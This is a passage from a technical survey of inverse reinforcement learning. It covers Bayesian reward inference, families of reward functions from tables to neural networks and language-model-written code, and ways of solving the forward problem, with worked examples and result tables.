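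With the maximum and $\beta = 1$, the ten trips in the route problem give $\theta \approx -1.15$ and a log-likelihood of $-0.803$. This is slightly better than the soft-optimal model's $-0.807$, but ten trips are too few to show which model is right. The learner averages 0.402 grass cells instead of exactly 0.4 because the likelihood depends on its choices only at the junctions the expert reached. The expert reached R on 90% of its trips, while the learner reaches it on about 91%. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that likelihoods of this kind can also have several peaks, so a gradient method may stop at the wrong one.

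### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

All the methods above return a single $\theta$, however little the data say about it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead. They start from a prior $P(\theta)$, which expresses what seems plausible before seeing any demonstrations, and combine it with a likelihood based on the optimal action-values:

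$$P(\theta\,|\,\text{demos}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{demos}} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_\theta(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_\theta(s,b)\big)}.$$

No simple formula describes this distribution, so the algorithm draws samples from it. It keeps the loop but replaces the gradient step with a random proposal. In each round, it picks a reward close to the current one, solves the forward problem for it, and compares the posterior probabilities of the two rewards. If the new reward is more probable, the algorithm accepts it. If not, the algorithm accepts it with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's, and otherwise keeps the current reward. Over many rounds, the time the algorithm spends near each reward becomes proportional to that reward's posterior probability.

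Suppose the current value in the route problem is $\theta = -1$ and the prior is flat. The ten trips are 0.81 times as likely under a proposal of $-1.5$ as under $-1$, so the algorithm accepts the proposal 81% of the time. It would accept $-3$ only about 1% of the time. The samples therefore spread over a wide range of moderately negative values, as they should after only ten trips.

When the algorithm has to produce one policy, it can average the sampled rewards and find the best policy for that average. Expected return is linear in the reward, so this policy also has the highest average return across the samples.

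The sampler needs no derivative of $Q^*_\theta$, and separate peaks in the likelihood are less of a problem because it can move to less probable rewards. But every proposal, even a rejected one, requires a forward solution, and approximating the posterior well may take thousands of proposals. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by starting each solve from the previous policy, which is often still optimal after a small change in the reward. If two rewards lead to the same action probabilities in every recorded state, the demonstrations cannot change their relative odds, which remain the same as in the prior.

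## How the reward function is written

The likelihood gradient for a soft-optimal learner can be split into two factors, only one of which involves the form of the reward. In terms of occupancy measures, it is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a), \qquad d(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

The visitation difference $d(s,a)$ is how often the expert visits a state-action pair minus how often the learner does, and it is computed from the demonstrations and the inner solve. The other factor, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$, depends on the reward family. It determines how a correction at one state-action pair changes the reward at others, including pairs that don't appear in the demonstrations.

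### One value per state

The most flexible reward on states is a table with a separate parameter for each one. The gradient of $r(s)$ is then 1 for its own parameter and 0 for the rest, so the outer update is

$$r(s) \leftarrow r(s) + \alpha\, d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ adds up $d(s,a)$ over the actions. A table needs no features and can express any reward on states. It is also a weighted sum whose features each mark one state, so the likelihood problem is concave under the same conditions as for other linear rewards.

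In the route problem, suppose five cells each have their own value, starting at zero. The loop ends with $-0.38$ for each of the two grass cells on "short", $-0.44$ for the grass cell on "cut", $+0.38$ for the junction R and $+0.81$ for a single path cell on "around". These values reproduce the expert's shares of 10%, 20% and 70% exactly. But only differences between the routes' returns affect behaviour, so the split between penalties on grass and bonuses on the path depends on the starting values. In a second park, every cell is new and still has a value of zero, so the robot would walk across the grass as readily as around it.

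### Weights on given features

Weighted features solve this problem by sharing parameters between states. One grass weight applies to every grass cell in every park. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta))$. With deterministic dynamics, or with the min-max objective, there is only one peak to find.

In exchange, the designer has to know which features matter. A weighted sum can only add up the separate effects of its features, so it can't express "grass is bad only when wet" from one feature for grass and one for wetness unless the designer adds a third feature for wet grass.

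If a feature is missing, the loop assigns that feature's effect to whichever available features correlate with it. Suppose an expert dislikes steep ground, with a reward of $-2$, and doesn't care about grass. There are three routes, and the designer has provided only the grass feature.

| Route | Expert's share | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Steep, grass | 6.3% | 26.6% |
| Flat, grass | 46.8% | 26.6% |
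| Flat, no grass | 46.8% | 46.8% |

The expert crosses grass on 53.2% of trips. To match this rate, the grass weight $\theta$ must satisfy $2e^\theta = 1 + e^{-2}$, which gives $\theta \approx -0.57$. The feature expectations then match exactly and the loop stops, but the learned reward penalises grass even though the expert doesn't dislike it. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of 53.2% more precise.

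The error grows in a new park where the choice is between flat grass and a steep bare path. The learner takes the steep path 64% of the time, compared with 12% for the expert. A slope feature would have exposed the problem in the original park, where the learner takes the steep route four times as often as the expert.

One remedy is to have a person teach the missing feature directly. In Bobu (2022), the person uses a few "feature traces" to teach a robot arm a concept such as horizontal distance from a laptop. A feature trace is a short recorded movement along which the feature steadily changes. The robot then learns the reward from demonstrations or corrections as usual. This method requires someone to notice that a feature is missing and to know what it is. Most other work has tried to make the reward family flexible enough that the algorithm can learn the features itself.

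### Functional gradients

Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to Search*, described a family of algorithms called LEARCH, which extends maximum margin planning to nonlinear costs. They point out that matching feature totals loses its justification once the reward is nonlinear, because two paths with equal totals can then have different returns. LEARCH therefore compares paths by their cost, which is the negative of the reward. Each round has four steps:

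1. Compute the cost of every state-action pair from its features.
2. Find the cheapest path with an ordinary planner, after making pairs off the example path artificially cheaper, as in maximum margin planning.
3. Label the features along the planned path $+1$, meaning that the cost should rise, and those along the expert's path $-1$.
4. Fit a regression model to the labels and add a multiple of it to the logarithm of the cost.

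The labels give corrections only for individual points. Fitting a regressor to them produces a function that extends the corrections to similar points elsewhere. Working with the logarithm of the cost keeps costs positive, which planners such as A* require.

Suppose every cell costs 1. The planned path has two grass cells and three gravel cells, so it costs 5, and the expert's path has six gravel cells, so it costs 6. (For simplicity, this leaves out the artificial discount in step 2.) A regression tree that splits on grass predicts $+1$ for grass and $(3-6)/9 = -1/3$ for gravel. With a step size of 0.5, grass now costs $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and gravel $e^{-1/6} \approx 0.85$. The planned path now costs 5.84 and the expert's 5.08, so after one update the expert's path has the lower cost.

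After many rounds, the log-cost is a sum of small regressors. The designer still supplies the input features but no longer has to combine them by hand. The researchers used LEARCH for legged locomotion, grasping and outdoor navigation, including hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving over natural terrain.

### Rewards built from logical rules

Boosted regressors can still fail when most features are irrelevant. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with FIRL, which builds a small set of features from a large collection of simple ones by alternating between two steps. It first solves a quadratic program to find state rewards that make the demonstrated actions optimal while staying close to what the current features can express. It then fits a regression tree to those rewards. Each leaf of the tree is a conjunction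 of tests, such as "in the right-hand lane and at top speed", and becomes a feature for the next round.

Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with earlier methods on a simulated motorway with many distracting features. One of these methods, MMPBoost, is Bagnell and colleagues' boosted version of maximum margin planning and a forerunner of LEARCH. The results below are for a "lawful" expert, who avoids speeding in the right-hand lane.

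| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started from a relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

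Boosting alone brought no improvement over linear weights. When boosting started from a relevant feature, the car matched the expert's average speed exactly, but videos showed it sometimes speeding in the right-hand lane, the one thing the expert avoided. "Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which introduced FIRL, explains that MMPBoost's classifiers only compare two paths, whereas FIRL's first step considers every state. The test comes from the same paper, and its many distractors suit a method that selects features.

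Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the logical rules but put a prior over them that favours short lists. They tested the method on objectworld, a grid of coloured objects. The true reward is $+1$ within three cells of colour 1 and two cells of colour 2, $-2$ near colour 1 only, and zero elsewhere. Their method found four rules, while FIRL found 21. The two rules with the largest weights, 8.6 and $-11.5$, were the correct conditions. The other two mentioned colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. Because the rules are readable, someone who already knows that colour 3 is irrelevant can easily spot this kind of mistake.

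### Gaussian-process rewards

Logical rules produce rewards that jump at thresholds. A Gaussian process instead assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) measured the similarity of two feature vectors with the kernel

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j\,(x_j - x'_j)^2\Big).$$

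The algorithm, GPIRL, learns the relevance weights $\lambda_j$ along with the reward. If $\lambda_j$ falls to zero, feature $j$ stops mattering. The reward parameters are the values $u$ at a limited number of "inducing points" in feature space, and the kernel interpolates between them:

$$r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u.$$

The matrix $K_{ru}$ holds the similarities between all states and the inducing points, and $K_{uu}$ holds those among the inducing points. If the only inducing point is a fully grassy cell with a reward of $-1.06$, a half-grassy cell with a relative similarity of 0.6 gets $-0.64$. A cell unlike any inducing point gets a reward near zero.

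GPIRL maximises the likelihood of a soft-optimal expert plus a Gaussian-process term that penalises complicated rewards. By the chain rule, and leaving aside the effect of luck in a finite sample, the gradient for $u$ is

$$K_{uu}^{-1}\big(K_{ur}\,d - u\big).$$

The product $K_{ur}\,d$ pools the visitation differences of similar states, and $-u$ pulls the reward back towards zero.

On 32-by-32 objectworlds, GPIRL's rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward when it had at least 16 demonstrations, even with distracting colours. Linear maximum entropy IRL could not represent the reward, and FIRL learned an overcomplicated one because it treats noisy demonstrations as optimal. On the simulated motorway, GPIRL performed only slightly better than the other methods on the training road but much better on new roads. The older methods had found rewards that worked on the training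 road but depended on the wrong features. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect linear methods to do about as well when good features are available.

Learning the kernel makes the objective non-concave, so GPIRL sometimes has to restart from random settings. Inverting $K_{uu}$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points, and a complicated reward needs many of them.

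### Neural rewards

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, which takes the same time to evaluate however many demonstrations it has learned from. The rest of the loop is the same as in linear maximum entropy IRL, and the visitation difference $d(s)$ is the error signal at the network's output. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer to find the gradient for each weight.

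To see one step in the route problem, take a network with a single hidden unit. Its input $x$ is 1 for grass and 0 otherwise, and

$$h = \max(0,\, w_1 x), \qquad r = w_2\,h.$$

Let $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -0.6$, so that grass has a reward of $-0.6$, as in round 2 of the worked example. The expert visits the three grass cells on 10%, 10% and 20% of trips and the learner on about 16.3%, 16.3% and 29.7%. The errors add up to $-0.222$, and cells without grass contribute nothing because their hidden unit is zero. The gradients are

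$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = -0.222 \times h = -0.222, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = -0.222 \times w_2 = 0.133.$$

A step of size 1 gives $w_2 = -0.822$ and $w_1 = 1.133$, so the reward for grass becomes $-0.93$. The linear update from the same point gave $-0.822$. The network's reward moved further because both layers changed.

Even this tiny network loses concavity. The settings $(1, -1.06)$ and $(2, -0.53)$ both give the best reward for grass, $-1.06$, but the setting halfway between them gives $-1.19$, which fits worse. And if $w_1$ starts below zero, the hidden unit is zero for grass as well, both gradients vanish and the reward never changes. Large networks with random starting weights rarely get stuck so completely, but they no longer come with a guarantee of reaching the best fit. (The section on updating the reward early covers what researchers can still prove.)

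A large network can also fit noise in the data. To limit this, Wulfmeier and colleagues add weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, as the penalty $\lambda\theta$ does in maximum margin planning. They also suggest dropout, which switches off random units during training.

In their objectworld tests, GPIRL learned a good reward from fewer demonstrations than the network, but the network did as well when given more. The network also overfitted slightly more when there were many distractors. It did better than GPIRL on a new test, binaryworld, where each cell is red or blue and the reward depends on how many of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue. Exactly four blue cells give a positive reward, exactly five give a negative one, and any other number gives zero. Similar-looking neighbourhoods can therefore have opposite rewards, which contradicts the Gaussian process's assumption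 of smoothness. Choi and Kim's method also did poorly, because it would need a separate rule for each of the $2^9 = 512$ colour patterns.

Wider convolutional filters, which apply the same small pattern detector across the whole map, let the network use the raw map instead of prepared features, but it then needed more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. *Watch This* (2016) later applied the same update to path planning in cities, with sensor measurements as the network's input.

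### States, actions and transitions

A reward can depend on the state alone, $r(s)$, on the state and action, $r(s,a)$, or on the whole transition, $r(s,a,s')$. A state-only reward is the most restrictive. It can penalise driving on grass, but it can't penalise a sharp left turn unless the state records how the agent arrived. Choi and Kim's model of San Francisco taxi drivers therefore combined features of the road, such as its speed limit, with features of the action, such as the angle of the turn.

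But a free value for every state-action pair is too flexible to be informative. Setting

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a|s)$$

makes any expert policy soft-optimal, as long as it gives every action some probability. If the soft values are all zero, then $Q = r$, and the soft value of each state is $\log\sum_a \pi_E(a|s) = \log 1 = 0$, as assumed. In the route problem, this gives $-2.30$ for "short" and $-0.11$ for "long" at A. The reward is then just the expert's policy in another notation, and it would still penalise "short" if the city paved over the grass. A later section covers attempts to separate such effects from what the expert wants.

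Transition rewards suit tasks where the outcome of an action matters. Suppose a robot loses 1 whenever it tries a gate and finds it shut. If the gate is open half the time, this is equivalent to a reward of $-0.5$ for each try. If the gate is later open 90% of the time, the expected transition reward correctly rises to $-0.1$, while a reward attached to the action stays at $-0.5$.

*Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) uses a neural reward of this kind. Its error signal is the difference in how often the expert and the learner make each transition. With plenty of data, that difference is $d(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)$, so it contains no information about the expert beyond $d(s,a)$. Any advantage comes from the assumptions built into the network and the features.

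### Rewards as program code

A short program can express rules that are awkward for the other families. The binaryworld reward, which would take hundreds of logical rules, fits in three lines of Python:

```
def reward(patch):               # the 3×3 cells around the agent
    blue = sum(cell == "blue" for cell in patch)
    return {4: 1.0, 5: -1.0}.get(blue, 0.0)
```

*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes several earlier forms of this idea, including reward machines, which are symbolic representations of a reward, and programs inferred from examples or preferences. Eureka, a 2023 system, used a language model to write reward code from a task description, then improved the code based on how well the trained agent performed.

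Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, infer the code from demonstrations instead. A program has no useful gradient, so they replace the outer update with an evolutionary search. A language model sees some expert trajectories and writes an initial set of reward functions. The search scores each one by

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1 - D_r)], \qquad D_r = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a|s)},$$

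where $D_r$ acts as the estimated probability that a state came from the expert. The language model then receives the better programs along with states they scored wrongly, and rewrites the code. Once the search has settled on a reward, reinforcement learning trains a policy on it, and the policy's own trajectories can join the "other" data for another round.

The table shows success rates on some tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained here on the true reward. GAIL (explained in the section on games) learns a neural reward.

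| Task | PPO, true reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks, one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The comparison with GAIL somewhat favours GRACE, because GRACE's code reads a grid that lists each object's type and colour, while GAIL's network has to interpret images. The language model may also have seen BabyAI during its own training, so Sapora and colleagues created new levels. On the new matching-door task, GRACE's success rate was less than half that of PPO. On BabyAI, the search never used the policy's trajectories, so it produced a reward that separates expert states from random ones, without the repeated correction that defines the IRL loop.

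GRACE ran the full loop for ten rounds on simulated robots. With one of its two language models, it scored 6,085 on a four-legged ant, compared with 5,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. On a humanoid, it scored 5,921 and GAIL scored 6,521. The researchers suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state, and they consider neural networks better suited to inputs such as images. Each robot task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

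A reward that identifies success correctly can also be hard to learn from. On the two-door task, agents trained with an early version of the reward got stuck, so the researchers had the language model rewrite the code to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's path. This sped up training, but the added terms are meant to guide the agent and are not evidence of what the expert values.

### Rewards on pretrained representations

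For images, much recent work takes its features from a network pretrained on large amounts of other data. If $\phi$ is the output of such a network and stays frozen, the reward $\theta^\top\phi(s)$ is linear in $\theta$ again, and the likelihood problem is concave again. The missing-feature problem also returns, since the reward cannot depend on anything that $\phi$ leaves out.

Many of these systems use the representation without the IRL loop. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes an earlier method, VIP, which learns a representation where the distance to a goal image can serve as the reward. The paper's own method reuses the visual encoder of the robot's existing policy and compares new states with the successful endpoints of the demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses demonstrations to improve the prompt of a vision-language model that acts as the reward. *Rewarding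 DINO* (2026) trains a small network on top of frozen image and text encoders. Unlike IRL, it learns from existing reward functions.

It is less clear how much a pretrained representation improves the reward. In *Cleanly-DINO* (2026), a model built on the pretrained image encoder DINOv2 worked well as the input to a robot's policy. When the scene's appearance changed, performance fell about half as much as with the raw DINOv2 features. As a source of reward, however, the model did not differ relevantly from TCN and TimeRewarder, two baselines that learn from the timing of video frames and were fitted to the same training data.

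## How the forward problem is solved

In the route problem, solving the forward problem takes a few lines of arithmetic. A realistic task may have millions of states, continuous movements or dynamics that nobody can write down. The forward solver then largely determines whether the loop is practical. The choice of solver depends mainly on whether the algorithm has the transition probabilities, can only try out policies, or has only recorded data.

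### Two passes through a known environment

If the transition function is available and the states fit in a computer's memory, dynamic programming solves the problem exactly. For a soft-optimal learner on a task of $T$ steps, a backward pass sets the soft value after the last step to zero and applies the soft Bellman equations one step at a time until it reaches the first. This gives the policy $\pi_t(a|s)$ for every step $t$. A forward pass then computes where the policy goes. It starts with the probability $D_0(s)$ of each starting state and moves the probabilities along one step at a time:

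$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a).$$

Summing $\gamma^t D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)$ over the steps gives the learner's occupancy measure, which is all the outer update needs from the inner solve. In the route problem at $\theta = -0.6$, the forward pass starts with probability 1 at A, sends 0.837 of it to R, and then sends 0.297 of the original amount on through "cut".

Each pass requires one small calculation for every combination of state, action and possible next state at each time step. With a million states, five actions, three possible outcomes per action and 100 steps, that is 1.5 billion calculations. A modern computer can do this quickly, even a few hundred times.

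Solving the forward problem over a grid of states soon becomes impractical for robot arms, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and each joint adds two variables, an angle and a velocity. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) tried maximum entropy IRL on a simulated arm by dividing its states and actions into a grid. The computation became intractable when the arm had more than two links.

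### A quadratic approximation around the demonstrations

Levine and Koltun's own method never computes a full policy. It applies to deterministic dynamics, where a starting state and a sequence of actions $u$ fix the whole path. If $r(u)$ is the path's total reward, the maximum entropy model gives the demonstration a probability of

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{r(u)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}.$$

The integral runs over every possible sequence of actions, which is what makes the problem hard. Levine and Koltun replace the reward with a quadratic approximation around the demonstration:

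$$r(\tilde u) \approx r(u) + (\tilde u - u)^\top g + \tfrac12 (\tilde u - u)^\top H (\tilde u - u).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The exponential of such a quadratic is a Gaussian bell curve, whose integral has a simple formula. For $d$ action variables, the result is

$$\log P(u) \approx \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log|{-H}| - \tfrac d2\log 2\pi.$$

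The first term penalises rewards under which a small change to the demonstration would have earned more. It is zero if the demonstration is at a peak of the reward and negative if it is on a slope near the peak. The second term favours rewards that fall steeply around the demonstration, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

Suppose a person tries to walk along the middle of a path, and the reward for being $u$ metres off-centre is $-\frac12\theta u^2$. If the average of $u^2$ over the demonstrations is 0.25, the average log-likelihood is $-0.125\,\theta + \frac12\log\theta$ plus a constant. Maximising the first term alone would drive $\theta$ to zero, and maximising the second alone would increase it without limit. Their sum is largest at $\theta = 4$.

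The loop can now change $\theta$ any number of times without solving a forward problem. Most of the remaining time is spent solving the linear system for $H^{-1}g$, which takes eight times as long when the path is twice as long. If the algorithm also treats the dynamics as linear near the demonstration, doubling the path length only doubles the time.

The formula compares a demonstration only with small variations of itself. This method can therefore learn well from a driver who takes every corner perfectly on a needlessly long route, whereas a method that assumes the whole route is close to optimal would infer the wrong reward. The drawback is that this method ignores the choice of route, which is often informative. In a continuous version of the route problem, it would learn nothing from the expert usually picking the route without grass.

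Levine and Koltun tested this on a navigation task whose reward had a peak surrounded by four pits. From examples that were only locally optimal, their method learned a reward that led to the right behaviour, while maximum entropy IRL on a grid did not, however many examples it had. On the arm, the quality of the learned reward changed little when they added links. They also recorded people driving a simulated car in different styles. The learned "aggressive" driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 for human demonstrations that the algorithm had not seen. The learned "tailgater" matched less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h against 115.3 for the humans.

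The method needs a fixed task length, features with usable derivatives and a known model of the dynamics. *Diversity in Action* (2020) later applied the same approximation to several interacting agents.

### Reweighting sampled paths

A robot that pours almonds into a cup has no formula for how they will fall, but it can pour them and observe the result. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) sought a method for such cases that did not require computing a near-optimal policy for every candidate reward.

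The likelihood gradient requires the average of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta(\zeta)$ over the learner's paths, which have probabilities $P_\theta(\zeta) = e^{r_\theta(\zeta)}/Z$. Suppose that the algorithm can only draw paths from some other distribution $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\sum_\zeta P_\theta(\zeta)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(\zeta) = \sum_\zeta q(\zeta)\,\frac{P_\theta(\zeta)}{q(\zeta)}\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(\zeta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta]}{\mathbb{E}_q[w]}, \qquad w(\zeta) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(\zeta)}}{q(\zeta)}.$$

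The unknown $Z$ is simply the average weight, $\mathbb{E}_q[w]$. With $N$ demonstrations $\zeta_i$ and a set of sampled paths $\zeta_j$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx \frac1N\sum_i \nabla_\theta r_\theta(\zeta_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(\zeta_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

This technique is called importance weighting. In the route problem, if a sampler chooses each action at A and at R with probability one half, the weights at $\theta = -0.6$ are as follows.

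| Route | Sampler's probability | $e^{r}$ | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grass cells | 0.50 | 0.301 | 0.602 | 16.3% |
| One grass cell | 0.25 | 0.549 | 2.195 | 29.7% |
| No grass | 0.25 | 1.000 | 4.000 | 54.1% |

The unweighted samples average 1.25 grass cells per trip. After weighting, the average is 0.622, matching the exact inner solve. When $\theta$ changes, the algorithm can keep the old samples and recompute only the weights.

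The probability of a path under $q$ includes the transition probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't have. But if the learner's distribution includes them too, as in Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 approximation, they cancel in the ratio and only the sampler's action probabilities remain. The method then has the same flaw as that approximation, which is that it treats luck as if it were choice. In the earlier example of the gated track, a trip on which the gate is open gets about 55 times the weight of one on which it is shut, although the robot made the same decision on both.

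Reweighting also works poorly when the sampler rarely does what the learner would do, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample fraction, $(\sum_j w_j)^2/(M\sum_j w_j^2)$ for $M$ samples. It is 0.64 in the example above, so 100 samples are about as useful as 64 drawn from the learner. At $\theta = -3$ it falls to 0.28, because the learner then avoids the grass on 95% of trips, while the sampler does so on only 25%. The problem is much worse in long tasks. If a trip crossed ten such parks in a row, the fraction at $\theta = -0.6$ would be about 1%.

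Boularias and colleagues reported learning good policies from a few demonstrations in simulated car racing, a gridworld and the game of ball-in-a-cup. Their method draws all its samples from one fixed distribution, so it depends on that distribution covering the paths that matter.

### Guided cost learning

The ideal sampler would choose paths in proportion to $e^{r_\theta}$. Every weight would then be equal, and no sample would be wasted. But that sampler is the soft-optimal policy, so finding it means solving the forward problem. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approach it gradually, improving the sampler and the reward together. They work with costs instead of rewards:

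1. Run the current controller several times.
2. Add the resulting paths to a pool of all the samples so far.
3. Use the pool and the demonstrations to update the cost with the weighted gradient.
4. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, and return to step 1.

In step 4, the algorithm fits linear models of how the robot moves near its current path and computes a better controller for those models. It limits how much the new controller can differ from the old one, because the models are accurate only near that path. The algorithm therefore updates the cost before it has fully solved the forward problem.

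The pool contains paths from many different controllers, so the weights use the average of the controllers' probabilities for each path. Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the samples when they trained on small batches. Otherwise the reward could keep rising around a demonstration that no sample resembled, without raising the estimate of $Z$.

A test on a simulated point mass supports using importance weights and the entropy term in step 4. The demonstrations came from known distributions, and the full method recovered both the average path and the spread around it fairly well. Without importance weights, the average was still about right but the spread was much too wide. Removing the entropy term reduced the spread to zero.

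The main experiments used a PR2, a research robot with two arms. A person moved an arm by hand to record 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. The researchers had tried writing a cost for this by hand, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other, the robot poured almonds into a cup it could locate only through its camera. The table compares guided cost learning with relative-entropy IRL, which Finn and colleagues extended to neural costs.

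| Task and form of cost | Relative-entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, linear layer only | 0% | 0% | – |

Guided cost learning used no more samples than relative-entropy IRL while learning the cost, so its advantage didn't come from extra data. Both methods started from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration, but only relative-entropy IRL kept drawing its samples from that controller. In simulation, methods that sample this way generally didn't improve with more samples of the same kind.

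The fall from 84.7% to 34% shows that the learned cost described good pouring only near the paths the algorithm had sampled. It was often a poor guide for a controller that started afresh with the cup somewhere else. Finn and colleagues suggest that on hard tasks one can keep the controller and discard the cost. This reverses Ng and Russell's argument that the reward is the most transferable part of what an algorithm learns.

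### Deep reinforcement learning

The controllers in guided cost learning are simple formulas that work near one path. Deep reinforcement learning, now a common solver for continuous control, trains a neural network to act in any state. One popular algorithm, soft actor-critic, suits a soft-optimal learner because it maximises reward plus entropy. It trains a "critic" network to estimate $Q(s,a)$ by moving each estimate closer to $r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$ on stored transitions. At the same time, it trains an "actor" network to choose actions with probabilities close to $\exp(Q-V)$.

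The algorithm doesn't need the transition function, since each stored transition is a sample from it. It can also learn from transitions that earlier policies collected, so when an outer update changes $\theta$, the loop can reuse them as long as it recomputes the rewards. To estimate the likelihood gradient, the loop runs the actor and averages over the resulting paths, without importance weights. The estimate is accurate only if the actor is close to soft-optimal for the current reward, which neural networks don't guarantee.

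### Solving from recorded data alone

Trying out half-trained policies is unacceptable in some settings, such as real traffic. Offline methods avoid this by learning only from recorded data, usually a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of transitions from other policies.

A model of the dynamics fitted to the transitions can be used as a simulator, but this tends to go wrong outside the data, because a forward solver searches for high returns and will exploit any model error that raises them. If no recorded robot ever walked into a hedge, the model might predict that robots can walk through it, and the solver would send the learner straight through the hedge to the goal. The outer update would then compare the expert with behaviour that is impossible in the real park, and change the reward accordingly.

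Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, a 2023 extension of the method of Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, adds a penalty to the forward problem. The learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + U(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat P$ is the fitted model and $U$ lowers the return wherever the model seems unreliable. CLARE, another method from 2023, is cautious in a different way. It compares the learner with a mixture of expert and other data, and gives the other data more weight where the records cover it well.

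Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid designing a penalty by estimating the reward and the dynamics together. Their method, BM-IRL, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s) + \lambda\log\hat P_\theta(s'|s,a)\big].$$

$\theta$ now parameterizes both the reward and the model. $\hat P_\theta$ is the expert's belief about how the environment works, and $\lambda$ represents how accurate the researcher assumes that belief is.

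A large $\lambda$ makes the learner cautious. The section on noisily optimal learners showed that the likelihood is the expert's return minus the learner's soft value at the start, which holds approximately here if the model is accurate on the expert's data. Changing the model so that the learner's value falls can therefore raise the likelihood. The second term keeps the model accurate where there are data. Where there are no data, nothing prevents the model from predicting bad outcomes, so the learner plans for something close to the worst case.

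In a small gridworld where diagonal moves were impossible, the model predicted fewer of them when $\lambda$ was larger. With a very small $\lambda$, the false moves tended to point towards the goal, a sign that the model had become too optimistic. Wei and colleagues also bound the difference between the learner's and the expert's returns. In the bound, the policy error is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the model error by a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 100 and 10,000, so small errors in the model can have a large effect on the difference in returns.

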